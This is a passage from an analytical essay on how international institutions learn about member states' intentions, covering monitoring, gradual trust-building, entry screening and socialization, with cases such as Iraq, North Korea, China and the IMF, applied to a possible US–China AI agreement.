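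Tight monitoring can also hide differences between members. Koremenos and her co-authors cite a model by Edward Schwartz and Michael Tomz in which a group can expel members who shirk. Under intermediate monitoring, some members shirk, and the group identifies and expels the less able ones. When monitoring is tight enough to deter everyone, the group can no longer tell its members apart this way. Most governments would accept that loss, since a partner deterred from cheating is safe whatever its intentions. They would regret it only if the agreement later had to cover something the monitors could not see.

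Weak monitoring also reduces what members learn, because states that cheat can still get clean reports. If inspectors never make a false accusation but miss half of all violations, five clean reports raise confidence from 50 to 73 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if inspectors catch every violation. If they miss nine in ten, five clean reports raise it only to 54 per cent.

### Iraq and North Korea

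Koremenos and colleagues remarked that states unwilling to accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally decline to sign it rather than sign and disobey. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed and built nuclear weapons, fit that description, but Iraq and North Korea signed the treaty and then violated it.

Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, so it had to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check it. The inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered that Iraq had been trying for years to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha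 that the earlier inspections had not covered.

The earlier clean reports were accurate, but they covered only the material that Iraq had chosen to declare. Iraq would have passed inspection with or without a hidden programme, so each report barely changed the odds that it had one.

Even the declared material was safe only while Iraq had no pressing need for it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the Iraqi government started a crash programme to turn its inspected reactor fuel into a weapon. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all there. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 stopped the work. Members could learn from two decades of compliance that Iraq would leave the fuel alone in ordinary times, but they could learn very little about what it would do in a war.

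Iraq's success in hiding its programme changed how the agency worked. Inspectors began to look for gaps in what a state had declared, to analyse traces of nuclear material, and to use intelligence from member governments. North Korea was the first major test of the new approach. It had joined the treaty in December 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors. The treaty gave it eighteen months to accept inspection, but it took more than six years.

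In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples from the site. Plutonium samples gradually build up americium through decay, so the proportions of the two show roughly when the plutonium was separated. The results pointed to several separations, and the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. American satellite photographs also suggested that North Korea was hiding two waste stores. When the agency demanded access to them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its departure that June, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

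North Korea's six-year delay in accepting inspectors was evidence of its intentions even before the samples, though a secretive government with nothing to hide might also have stalled. The samples were much stronger evidence because they indicated that North Korea had submitted a false account of its plutonium, which a cooperative state would rarely do. The false account was therefore close to the first-round violation in the table.

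Still, the inspectors had established what North Korea had done, but not what it would settle for. It might have wanted nuclear weapons whatever it was offered, or been willing to trade them for security and aid. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a separate programme to enrich uranium. Observers still disagree about whether North Korea ever meant to give up its weapons.

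The two cases do not refute the idea that demanding entry conditions can screen out exploitative states. When Iraq joined, membership gave it access to civilian nuclear technology and required it to open only declared sites to inspectors, so an exploitative state could easily meet the conditions. The Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme under a treaty that had no inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since tried to tighten its conditions with a 1997 agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but states may choose whether to accept it.

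### Starting small

If conduct is informative only when cheating is tempting, members need to tempt a newcomer without risking too much. They can start with a low-stakes agreement and expand it if both sides comply. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) showed formally that small cooperative gestures can build trust within a group whose members do not trust each other at first. For this to work, trustworthy states must be willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are, according to *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (also Kydd 2000).

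*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a version of the model with two states and two rounds. A security dilemma arises when states that want only to be safe end up threatening each other because neither can be sure of the other's aims. In each round, both states choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, a state of the cooperative type receives 2 and a state of the exploitative type receives 1. If only one cooperates, it loses 1, and the state that cheats receives 1 if it is the cooperative type and 2 if it is the exploitative type. If neither cooperates, both receive nothing. After the first round, each state sees what the other did.

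In a single round, a cooperative state with these payoffs should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to be cooperative. If two cooperative states each put that chance at 20 per cent, they would refuse a single large agreement that would have benefited both.

With two rounds, the outcome depends on how large the first is compared with the second. The next table shows what each type can expect in total from each opening move. It assumes that cooperative states open by cooperating, that exploitative states open by cheating, and that each side cooperates in the second round only with a partner that opened by cooperating. An exploitative state that opens by cooperating can therefore cheat its partner in the second round.

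| Size of the first round, compared with the second | Cooperative state: cooperates first / does not | Exploitative state: cooperates first / cheats first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 |

When the first round is a tenth of the size of the second, both cooperative and exploitative states do better by cooperating in it. The exploitative state cooperates for a chance at larger gains in the second round, so its good behaviour reveals little about its type. When the rounds are the same size, a cooperative state finds it too dangerous to cooperate in the first. When the first round is half the size of the second, the cooperative state does best by cooperating and the exploitative state by cheating, so their behaviour shows which is which. With these payoffs, that happens whenever the first round is between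 40 and 67 per cent of the size of the second.

Kydd claims that a suitable size for the first round always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. The calculation supports this, but the range of suitable sizes narrows quickly as trust falls. If each side puts the chance that the other is cooperative at 10 per cent, the first round must be between 20 and 25 per cent of the size of the second. At 1 per cent, it must be between 2 and 2.04 per cent. Diplomats cannot measure the value of an agreement that precisely, so in practice the method is likely to fail for the most distrustful pairs, which need it most.

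Members can learn more in longer relationships. The economist Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses partners who choose the stakes together and can betray each other at any time. In the best outcomes, the stakes generally start low and grow, good and bad partners soon become distinguishable, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

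Experiments support the general idea. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) had students at the University of Wisconsin play a two-stage game with anonymous partners. In each stage, a player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The total at stake was fixed, but the share held back for the second stage varied. A computer set this share in earlier sessions, and the players proposed it in the new ones. Pairs earned the most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first stage and the rest in the second. When much more was held back, more players cooperated at first to look trustworthy, and their cooperation became a worse guide to what they would do next.

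Players also learned to propose shares close to the best one, and they earned more from that share when they chose it themselves than when the computer chose it. This gives two governments some reason to design their own sequence of steps instead of taking one from a mediator. But the players had little to lose, and they knew exactly how much was at stake in each stage. In an AI agreement, nobody would know how much was at stake in the second stage, because the value of a future system is uncertain. Slow steps also may not suit a fast-moving technology.

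Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model by paying volunteers according to the model's incentives. As the model predicts, cooperative players were best at identifying each other when the first round was of intermediate size, but the effect was much smaller than the model implies. Even the most credible opening moves left players quite unsure about each other, and pairs of cooperative players often ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, which contradicts Kydd's claim but fits the narrowing range.

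For AI, the US–China incident channel could be the small first step, and later steps could add testing methods and then laboratory visits. If both governments used the channel only for accidents that newspapers had already covered, they would be in the top row of the table.

### The objection that intentions cannot be known

Some scholars doubt that any of these methods can work between great powers. Offensive realists, most famously Mearsheimer, hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and therefore compete for power to protect themselves. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, gave the most detailed defence of the claim that intentions are unknowable in this way. He summarised it for policymakers in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

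Rosato points out that only a state has direct knowledge of its own plans. Even in a democracy, a handful of people plan the use of force against a major rival, and they can keep their plans secret or lie about them. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, which he thinks is always ambiguous. For example, a state that wants only security may seek it peacefully or by destroying its rivals. Like Fearon, he adds that states have reasons to misrepresent what they want.

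Rosato is equally sceptical about institutions. He argues that joining the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations or the United Nations proved little about a state's intentions, because none of them explicitly required members to renounce force or allowed penalties against those that broke the rules. This is too strong for the United Nations, whose charter tells members to refrain from the threat or use of force and lets the Security Council impose sanctions. But the five permanent members can veto any sanctions against themselves, so joining did require little of the great powers, which are Rosato's subject. His argument is weaker against an institution with inspections, which can provide evidence beyond what members say about themselves.

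Rosato also considers past conduct a poor guide, because it predicts future conduct only if the same leader faces the same circumstances with the same goals. Even a state that correctly identifies a rival's intentions today doesn't know what they will be in ten years. He concluded that Washington and Beijing could say or do little to reassure each other and that intense competition was virtually inevitable if China's rise continued.

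Realists have also attacked the idea of starting small. Yoder and Haynes report their objection that any signal safe enough for a frightened cooperative state to send is also safe enough for an exploitative state to copy. Kydd's model answers this by showing that, if states are rational, some signals are safe enough for a cooperative state to send but too risky for an exploitative one to copy. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states but may still describe how real people behave, given what their own volunteers did.

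Yarhi-Milo's study of real governments, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), similarly argues that leaders judge an adversary partly by their own theories and by vivid personal impressions, sometimes ignoring costly signals, while intelligence agencies concentrate on counting the adversary's weapons. An institution might therefore produce good evidence of a rival's intentions that leaders never use.

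Another reply is that governments can cooperate even though intentions are uncertain. In the model above, a cooperative state needs only a 50 per cent chance that its partner is cooperative, and less if being cheated would do less harm. Charles Glaser, who with Kydd and others answered Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), has long argued that cooperating may be less risky for a highly uncertain state than starting an arms race with a rival that might have been peaceful. Cooperation is harder to justify when one betrayal would be disastrous. If being cheated meant a loss of 20 instead of 1, the cooperative state would need to be about 95 per cent sure of its partner.

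Optimists also argue that many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Rosato rejects this argument in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book. By Bayes' rule, the optimists are right if the clues are independent, as the five compliant rounds were. Each round was weak evidence, but together they raised confidence to 91 per cent. Rosato is right if a single deception produces all the clues. A government that has decided to look cooperative will attend the meetings, file the reports and send friendly scientists, so its rivals should count all of this as one piece of evidence. Clues that the government would find hard to coordinate, such as foreign inspectors' findings and defectors' accounts, deserve more weight.

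In the same book, Rosato examines periods that others regard as times of trust between great powers, including the rapprochement between Britain and the United States and Franco-German relations in the early years after the First World War. He argues that the governments involved still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage. Even if he is right, these cases show only that trust between great powers is rare, and a government can learn something useful about a rival without trusting it.

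His point that intentions change, whether because of membership or something else, is harder to answer. Suppose that before each round of the earlier example there is a one in ten chance that a new leader or a crisis turns a cooperative state exploitative, or the reverse. However many compliant rounds members then see, their confidence that the state is cooperative never rises above about 85 per cent, and it drifts back towards 50 when they stop watching. Change therefore limits what members can learn from conduct, but it limits what they can learn from a demanding entry requirement even more, because a state meets that requirement only once. Later inspections at least give members a chance to notice that a new government has different intentions.

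## Does membership change states, or do institutions pick those that already agree?

Membership may change what a state wants, as constructivists hold, so a newcomer may behave well because of the other members' influence. Or it may have always meant to behave well and joined for that reason. Both explanations predict much the same conduct after entry. To tell them apart, scholars need to know how the state behaved before it joined and why its behaviour changed.

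### How a group can change a state

Socialization is a change in a state's aims or habits that comes from taking part in a group. Scholars had invoked it for years without explaining how it worked. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tried to explain it by studying China's diplomats from around 1980, when China was a novice beginning to join international security institutions, until 2000. He distinguished three mechanisms, which he called mimicking, social influence and persuasion.

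In mimicking, a newcomer copies established members because it does not yet know how to operate among them. It opens the same kinds of offices and writes the same kinds of papers.

In social influence, a state conforms because it wants the group's approval or fears disgrace. Johnston distinguishes this from ordinary bargaining, in which a state conforms in return for money, technology or protection. Approval works only on a state that cares what this group thinks of it, and it should work better with a larger audience.

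Persuasion occurs when a state's representatives come to believe what others in the group believe. Some Soviet scientists and officials seem to have changed their minds this way through contact with the West.

| Mechanism | Why the state conforms | Have its aims changed? | What to expect when the group stops watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking | Copying is the easiest way to function | No | It keeps the routines while they are convenient |
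| Social influence | It wants praise or fears disgrace | No | It conforms less |
| Persuasion | Its officials have come to agree | Yes | It goes on conforming |

Persuading a diplomat does not necessarily change his government's position. Bondanella (2009), in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence*, makes this point about much of the research on socialization. She expected contact between ministers to matter more than contact between an organisation's permanent staff, because ministers can change policy when they return home.

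### China in arms-control and regional security bodies

Johnston interviewed Chinese and foreign diplomats and read Chinese writings on arms control, including some that circulated only inside the government. He worked largely by elimination. For each decision, he asked whether threats, payments or a change in China's military position could explain it equally well, and then which of the social mechanisms fit best.

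He linked mimicking to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva where governments negotiate arms treaties. China took its seat there in 1980 with hardly any arms-control specialists. Over the next two decades it built a delegation, submitted working papers in the forum's usual style and trained experts, and in 1997 its foreign ministry opened a separate arms-control department. A government can copy all this without wanting to limit any weapon, but the copying left China with officials whose careers depended on arms control and who had reason to argue for staying involved.

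The main case for social influence is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve an American lead in warhead design. During the negotiations China gave up its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and it signed that September. Johnston found no threat or payment large enough to explain the signature, but Chinese officials did talk about how staying out would affect China's image as a responsible major power.

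However, the concession was smaller than it looks. China completed a series of tests in July 1996, weeks before it signed the treaty, and has never ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either, so China's failure to do so is weak evidence about China in particular.

China's choices about landmines also fit the view that it cooperates to protect its image. In 1996 it accepted stricter rules on their use under a convention on conventional weapons. The following year it refused to join the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, but the United States and Russia also refused, so China did not stand out. If fear of isolation drives Chinese cooperation, a dialogue between only Washington and Beijing will produce little of it, because there is no wider group for China to be isolated from.

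Johnston's evidence for persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that Southeast Asian governments founded in 1994 and that includes China and the United States. Chinese officials at first suspected that others would use it to gang up on China, especially over the South China Sea. By 1997 China was co-hosting a meeting on confidence-building with the Philippines, a rival claimant there. The Chinese officials who handled the forum had also begun to argue to their own colleagues that talks among many countries could serve China's security, which is better evidence that they believed it than speeches to foreigners would be.

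This case calls for caution because only a small group of officials seems to have changed its mind, and people who tell a foreign scholar that dialogue persuaded them may be saying what he hopes to hear. Membership also required very little, since the forum works by consensus and imposes no binding duties. China continued to resist giving it a larger role in preventing disputes. A realist would say China simply learned that the forum was harmless and useful for promoting an alternative to American alliances. Johnston considered such explanations, but with one country and no comparison group he could not rule them out completely. His study also ends in 2000, when China was much weaker than it is now.

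### What this means for learning

If membership changes what a state wants, observing a member does not show what it wanted before it joined. Suppose a hundred states enter an institution, 50 cooperative and 50 exploitative, and over ten years persuasion turns 20 of the exploitative ones cooperative. Members who could then judge one another perfectly would count 70 cooperative states, though only 50 arrived that way. If they inferred from this count that they could safely share sensitive technology with seven in ten similar newcomers on the first day, they would be wrong about two of the seven.

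A government that only wants to know whether it can rely on a partner from now on may not care whether membership made the partner reliable or it already was. The difference matters when members decide how much to give a newcomer at the start, because a state that becomes trustworthy only after years of membership can do harm before then.

Mimicking and social influence cause a different problem, because they improve a state's conduct without changing its aims. In the earlier example, five compliant rounds raised members' confidence in a newcomer from 50 to 91 per cent. If the wish for approval made exploitative states comply 85 per cent of the time instead of 60, the same five rounds would raise it only to about 64 per cent.

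### The selection effect in a monetary treaty

Johnston could not compare China with a similar country that stayed outside. Statistical studies can compare many states, and the most instructive debate in that research is about the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Members of the IMF may accept Article VIII of the fund's treaty, which forbids them to restrict payments to foreigners for things such as imports. Governments short of foreign currency are tempted to break this promise. In a 2000 study, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than similar countries that had not. She thought the legal promise made restrictions more damaging to a government's reputation.

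Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that signatories were different from the start. The IMF usually encourages a member to sign only after it has removed most of its restrictions. Comparing signatories with other countries is therefore like testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. The two groups may already differ in health, so the researcher cannot tell how much of the difference the drug caused. This is a selection effect, in which members behave well because the states that joined were already behaving well.

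Simmons's records cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, and other countries in 76 per cent. But von Stein showed that much of the improvement came before signing. Even long before they signed, future signatories restricted payments less often than countries that never signed. About four years before signing, their restrictions fell sharply, and by then they were already behaving like countries that had signed. They restricted payments least often in the year they signed and more often afterwards.

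Simmons had controlled for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. Von Stein also wanted to control for unmeasurable ones, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Her model has one equation for whether a country signs and two for whether it restricts payments, one for signatories and one for the rest. Some countries sign although their measurable circumstances suggest they would not, so something unmeasured must have influenced them. Von Stein found that these countries also tended to restrict payments less than their circumstances suggested. The correlation between the unmeasured influences on signing and on restricting payments was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. The corresponding correlation for countries that had not signed was weaker and could have been due to chance.

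After this correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments soon after it had freed them, and had almost no effect later. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly by screening countries, since they must make an effort to qualify. She also suggested that the IMF is better at keeping out "bad apples" than at getting good ones to sign. If so, observers can learn more from a country's signing than from its not signing.

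### Can a treaty screen and constrain at once?

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied to von Stein that treaties can both screen and constrain. Because breaking a promise has bad consequences, the governments that make one are mostly those that expect to keep it. Once they have made it, they try harder to keep it when circumstances turn against them. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that von Stein had misread the improvement before signing. A government that reforms in order to sign is responding to the treaty, so part of the change she attributed to selection may be an effect of the treaty.

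Von Stein had anticipated this argument. She reasoned that a government that reformed for its reputation as a signatory should not have let its conduct slip after signing, and that the countries that eventually signed had differed from non-signatories for decades. Her evidence for the first point is weaker, because a government might reform to gain admission and relax once it was in.

Simmons and Hopkins also disputed von Stein's statistics. They noted that she had changed several parts of Simmons's analysis at once, including how it accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. When they reran von Stein's model without the unmeasured influences, the estimated effect one year after a restriction rose only from 13 to 16 points. Selection on unmeasured factors therefore explained about a quarter of the gap between 13 and 27. They added that one variable in von Stein's equation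 for signing predicts the outcome almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable however much data she uses.

Simmons and Hopkins used matching. They followed 66 countries that signed, from four years before signing to one year after, and paired each with a similar country over a six-year period in which that country did not sign. The countries in each pair had the same record of restrictions over the first four years and were alike in such things as income and growth. Simmons and Hopkins also matched them on openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which they used as signs of a government's will to liberalise.

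| Comparison | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| Raw records | 50 percentage points |
| Simmons's 2000 study, allowing for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein, also allowing for unmeasured differences | 13 points at first, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, comparing matched countries | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

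The matched comparison seems to vindicate Simmons, but the margin of error on its last figure runs from 4 to 43 points, which includes von Stein's estimate as well as Simmons's. The method also cannot account for anything the researchers did not measure. Many of the countries that accepted Article VIII were quite unlike those that did not. About a third of the 66 signatories had no close match, and the estimated chance of signing averaged 43 per cent for countries that signed but only 2 per cent for the comparison periods.

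Both sides' results support the claim that signatories were a select group and that signing had some effect at first, but they leave open how large the effect was and how long it lasted. The IMF could also watch a country's restrictions for years before encouraging it to sign, because payment restrictions are hard to hide from the people trying to make payments. An AI institution may lack this advantage.

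### Do institutions keep out dangerous states?

Donno, Metzger and Russett (2015), in *Screening out Risk*, looked for the same pattern in security. They examined which states joined which intergovernmental organisations from 1951 to 2000. States that posed a greater security risk, judged largely by their involvement in conflicts, were less likely to be members. Organisations with a security mandate and those with elaborate institutions were especially selective. Earlier researchers had sometimes credited these kinds of organisation with promoting peace the most.

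Membership can appear to reduce conflict even when it has no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 states are dangerous, each with a 30 per cent chance of starting a conflict in a given decade, and the other 80 each have a 5 per cent chance. An organisation admits 60 of the safer states and two of the dangerous ones, and doesn't change any state's behaviour. On average, about 6 per cent of its members will start a conflict, compared with 17 per cent of the states outside. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that membership had cut the risk by almost two-thirds.

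The finding supports the view that organisations sort applicants, but it is weaker evidence for M2, the conjecture that doubt about preferences makes entry stricter. A record of fighting is public, so members may be avoiding states they already know are dangerous.

Members also favour admitting states that share their foreign-policy interests. Davis and Pratt (2020) call this "geopolitical discrimination" and compare international organisations to social clubs. If governments choose partners this way even for economic organisations, a researcher can infer little from members' agreement about whether membership caused it.

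### Do members come to want the same things?

One way around the problem is to ask whether pairs of states grow more alike as they spend time in the same organisations. Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, measured this using votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Their scale runs from −1, for two governments that always vote in opposite ways, to 1, for two that always vote alike. Britain has a high score with the United States, and North Korea has a low one.

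They found strong statistical support for convergence, both worldwide and within regions. The pattern fitted slow change better than the short-term effect of members learning facts from one another. Loosely organised bodies had no such effect, which suggests that occasional summits do little to bring rivals' aims together. Convergence was also weaker between states of very unequal power. The United States and China are closer to equal in power than most pairs that include the United States, which makes them a favourable case in this respect.

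Bondanella's dissertation, which covers 1975 to 1991, examined what kind of organisation matters. She counted the committees, working groups and other bodies in which two states met, and compared the count with how similarly they voted five years later. Pairs that shared more of these bodies converged more, as did pairs with a common culture. She expected shared membership to have more effect on states with similar political systems, but the results pointed the other way, possibly because similar governments already agreed on more and had less room to converge.

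These results are less decisive than they look. Bondanella controlled for lasting differences between pairs of states, such as belonging to the same voting bloc, but pairs that are already converging may also choose to join more organisations. Organisations also give their members incentives and sometimes put pressure on them, so two governments may align their policies without wanting the same thing. For this reason, *Do intergovernmental organizations have a socialization effect on member state preferences?* (Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin, 2022) measures preferences from the speeches that governments give in the General Assembly's annual debate instead of from their votes. Speeches are less exposed to this pressure, but governments also face few consequences for saying things in them that they don't mean.

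Even genuine convergence does not show which state changed its aims. Two states may come to vote alike because the newcomer adopted the older member's aims, because the older member adopted the newcomer's, or because each moved toward the other. A vote on a General Assembly resolution, which is not binding, also does not show whether a government would honour a burdensome limit on its own technology.

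### Did engaging China fail?

The largest attempt to change a rival by including it was American policy towards China from the 1970s. In *The China Reckoning* (2018), Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on Asia policy under Barack Obama, argued that it had failed. They wrote that successive administrations had expected trade, diplomacy and membership of international institutions to open China's economy, loosen its politics and reconcile it to the American-led international order. China had instead kept a state-directed economy, tightened political control and challenged American power in Asia. They wanted a policy that relied less on hopes of changing China.

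Johnston argued in *The Failures of the "Failure of Engagement" with China* (2019) that critics of engagement had misdescribed its purpose. American officials had mostly wanted to draw China into institutions and influence its conduct abroad, and those who hoped for democracy generally treated it as a distant possibility. The policy had successes when measured against these more modest aims. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, signed the test ban and tightened controls on its arms-related exports. Johnston also rejected the idea of a single international order that a state either accepts or opposes, since both China and the United States support some sets of rules and resist others.

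The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success. The evidence supports Campbell and Ratner on China's politics, which became more repressive under Xi Jinping, and Johnston on arms control in the 1990s. It is harder to know what China would have done if the United States had tried to keep it out. Neither side can settle this with the methods used for the IMF, because no similar country stayed outside.

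China's record also varies with the subject. When it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted terms that were in some respects stricter than those of older members. It has since complied with many rulings against it, but its subsidies and state-owned companies still draw constant complaints. It ratified the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, then in 2016 rejected a tribunal's ruling under the convention against its claims in the South China Sea. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with Washington to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing tends to concede least where it sees the Communist Party's authority or China's territory at stake. AI affects the party's authority through control of information, but an agreement on accidents or biological weapons would not have to.

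Three accounts of China's intentions fit this history. China may have wanted much the same things throughout, concealing them at first and pursuing them more openly as it grew stronger. Its aims may have changed when Xi took power in 2012. Or participation may have persuaded some officials, as Johnston found, and those officials may later have lost the argument at home. If China concealed its aims, its good conduct in the 1990s was imitation, and American officials were wrong to be reassured by it. If its aims changed, that conduct may have been sincere without showing how China would act later.

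Members can learn about a newcomer's intentions by admitting it, even if membership doesn't change it. By 2018 many American officials thought they understood China's aims better than their predecessors had in 2001, and they had learned much of this from dealing with China. But China's economy grew about tenfold in dollar terms over those seventeen years, so the United States became more confident about China's intentions only after China had become much harder to influence.

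Two export-control groups allow a closer comparison of inclusion and exclusion. In 2004 China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict sales of missile equipment. The members did not admit it because some doubted that it controlled its own exporters. In the same year the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear sales, admitted China. The group's rules forbid members to sell reactors to countries such as Pakistan that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. China later supplied Pakistan with more reactors and claimed that an agreement from before it joined allowed the sales.

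China stayed outside the missile regime but promised to follow its original guidelines, and the United States repeatedly penalised Chinese companies for sales that it said broke them. Other governments had to rely largely on intelligence about those sales, and Beijing could dispute the allegations or blame individual companies. In the nuclear group, China had to defend an official decision to the other members under rules it had accepted. Membership of that group did not stop China's sales, but it showed the other members that China would stretch an exemption to help an ally, which they had not learned from its application.

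## Does admitting uncertain states early weaken what members commit to?

A group that admits a doubtful state in order to observe it also gives that state a say in its decisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any member, including China, can block a change. When India applied to join in 2016 with American support, China objected that India had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the application stalled.

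The depth of an agreement is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If members soften the rules to win over a reluctant state, the agreement loses depth, which critics of early admission call dilution. This can happen even when members know what the reluctant state wants. If they do not know, they also risk softening the rules for a state that would have accepted strict ones.

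### One rule for five states

Suppose five states are negotiating a limit on a dangerous activity, measured from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a complete ban). The states prefer limits of 8, 7, 6, 3 and 2. None will agree to a stricter limit than it prefers, and each does only what the agreement requires.

| Arrangement | Limits the states adopt | Total restraint |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree on one common limit by consensus | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 |
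| The three most willing states agree on one common limit | 6, 6, 6, 0, 0 | 18 |
| All five join, each with its own limit | 8, 7, 6, 3, 2 | 26 |

If all members must accept the same limit, the state that prefers 2 can veto anything deeper. Including the two reluctant states cuts the combined restraint of the other three from 18 to 6, while the two add only 4 of their own.

In the totals, a unit of restraint has the same value whichever state provides it. If the two reluctant states carried out most of the dangerous activity, their restraint would matter more. The broad agreement would be better than the small one if a unit of their restraint were worth more than three units from the others. This could easily be true of AI, since two countries build the most capable systems.

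Suppose the three willing states do not know what a fourth state wants, and must decide whether to admit it before they negotiate the limit. If it prefers 7, the four settle on 6 each, for a total of 24. If it prefers 2, all four drop to 2, for a total of 8. If the two are equally likely, admitting it yields 16 on average, less than the 18 they could have without it. They should admit it only if they think it is more than 62.5 per cent likely to prefer 7.

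Members who weaken a rule to include a doubtful state also lose some of the information they hoped to gain by including it, because they can learn less from its compliance. If the rule were so easy to follow that an exploitative state complied 90 per cent of the time, the five compliant rounds in the earlier example would raise members' confidence only to 57 per cent, not 91.

### Admitting the most committed states first

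Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that founders can protect the depth of cooperation by controlling the order in which states join. In their model, states want different levels of cooperation, and members choose a single level for everyone by a two-thirds vote. They concluded that large institutions tend to become deeper if they start with few members than with many.

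An example with eleven states shows how this can happen. The states are numbered from 1, the most committed, to 11, the least, and each prefers a slightly weaker limit than the state before it does. Members start with no limit and can tighten or loosen it one step at a time. If all eleven vote from the start, every step needs eight votes. They tighten the limit to the one state 8 prefers, then stop because only seven states want to go further. If the first five states found the institution alone, each step needs four votes, so they tighten the limit to the one state 4 prefers.

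The founders can then admit the other six without losing that depth. With all eleven as members, only seven want to loosen the limit, one short of the eight votes they need. The same states end up with a much deeper agreement because of the order in which they joined.

The less committed states will not join on those terms unless membership brings them other benefits or their aims change, so the founders have to wait, perhaps for years.

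The model also assumes that a government that loses a vote still obeys the result, though in practice it could cheat or refuse to sign. A more important assumption for dealing with rivals is that the founders know which states are most committed. If they are unsure of a rival's intentions, they do not know where it belongs in the order of admission, and need something like a demanding entry requirement to find out.

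Under consensus, late joiners cannot loosen a rule without the founders' agreement, but any of them can block a tighter one. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises the possibility that this makes the world trade system, which works by consensus, worse at promoting cooperation as more states join, even if a large founding membership does not make the original agreement shallow.

### Starting broad and deepening later

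Some international lawyers recommend the opposite order. They would admit nearly every state, start with soft commitments that have few targets or deadlines, and expect members to want stronger ones as they talk and share information. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) calls this school transformationalist because it relies on participation to change what states want. According to Downs, the school also recommends making decisions by near unanimity and negotiating instead of using coercive enforcement. Like soft commitments, these practices make joining less threatening, which helps to achieve near-universal membership.

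Downs and his colleagues tested the strategy on fifty environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Fourteen had all four features when states signed them. Seven others had started small, with much stronger enforcement, and admitted more states in sequence. The researchers scored each agreement's depth by comparing how members behaved when it was signed with recent published accounts of its effects.

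On this scale, which Downs called crude, the median sequential agreement was 53 per cent deeper than the median transformational one. Nearly a third of the transformational agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference in depth remained significant after the researchers controlled for the number of members. The sequential agreements had also grown by an average of 308 per cent, which is evidence against the worry that states will not join an institution they did not help create.

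The comparison is better evidence that small, strict agreements can grow than that starting small makes them deep. The sequential group had only seven agreements, which differed from the others in both enforcement and order of admission, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two. Governments that already wanted deep cooperation may also have chosen to start small, a selection effect like the one in the monetary treaty. The growth figure is less impressive than it sounds, because growing from five members to twenty is a 300 per cent increase, while an agreement that starts with nearly everyone has little room to grow.

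Downs also doubted that discussion is the usual reason governments change their aims. He thought changes in technology and prices mattered more. The United States could lead the effort to protect the ozone layer partly because its main producers of ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had developed substitutes, which gave large companies such as DuPont reason to lobby for a treaty. Governments also get information from sources outside an institution, such as the press and campaign groups.

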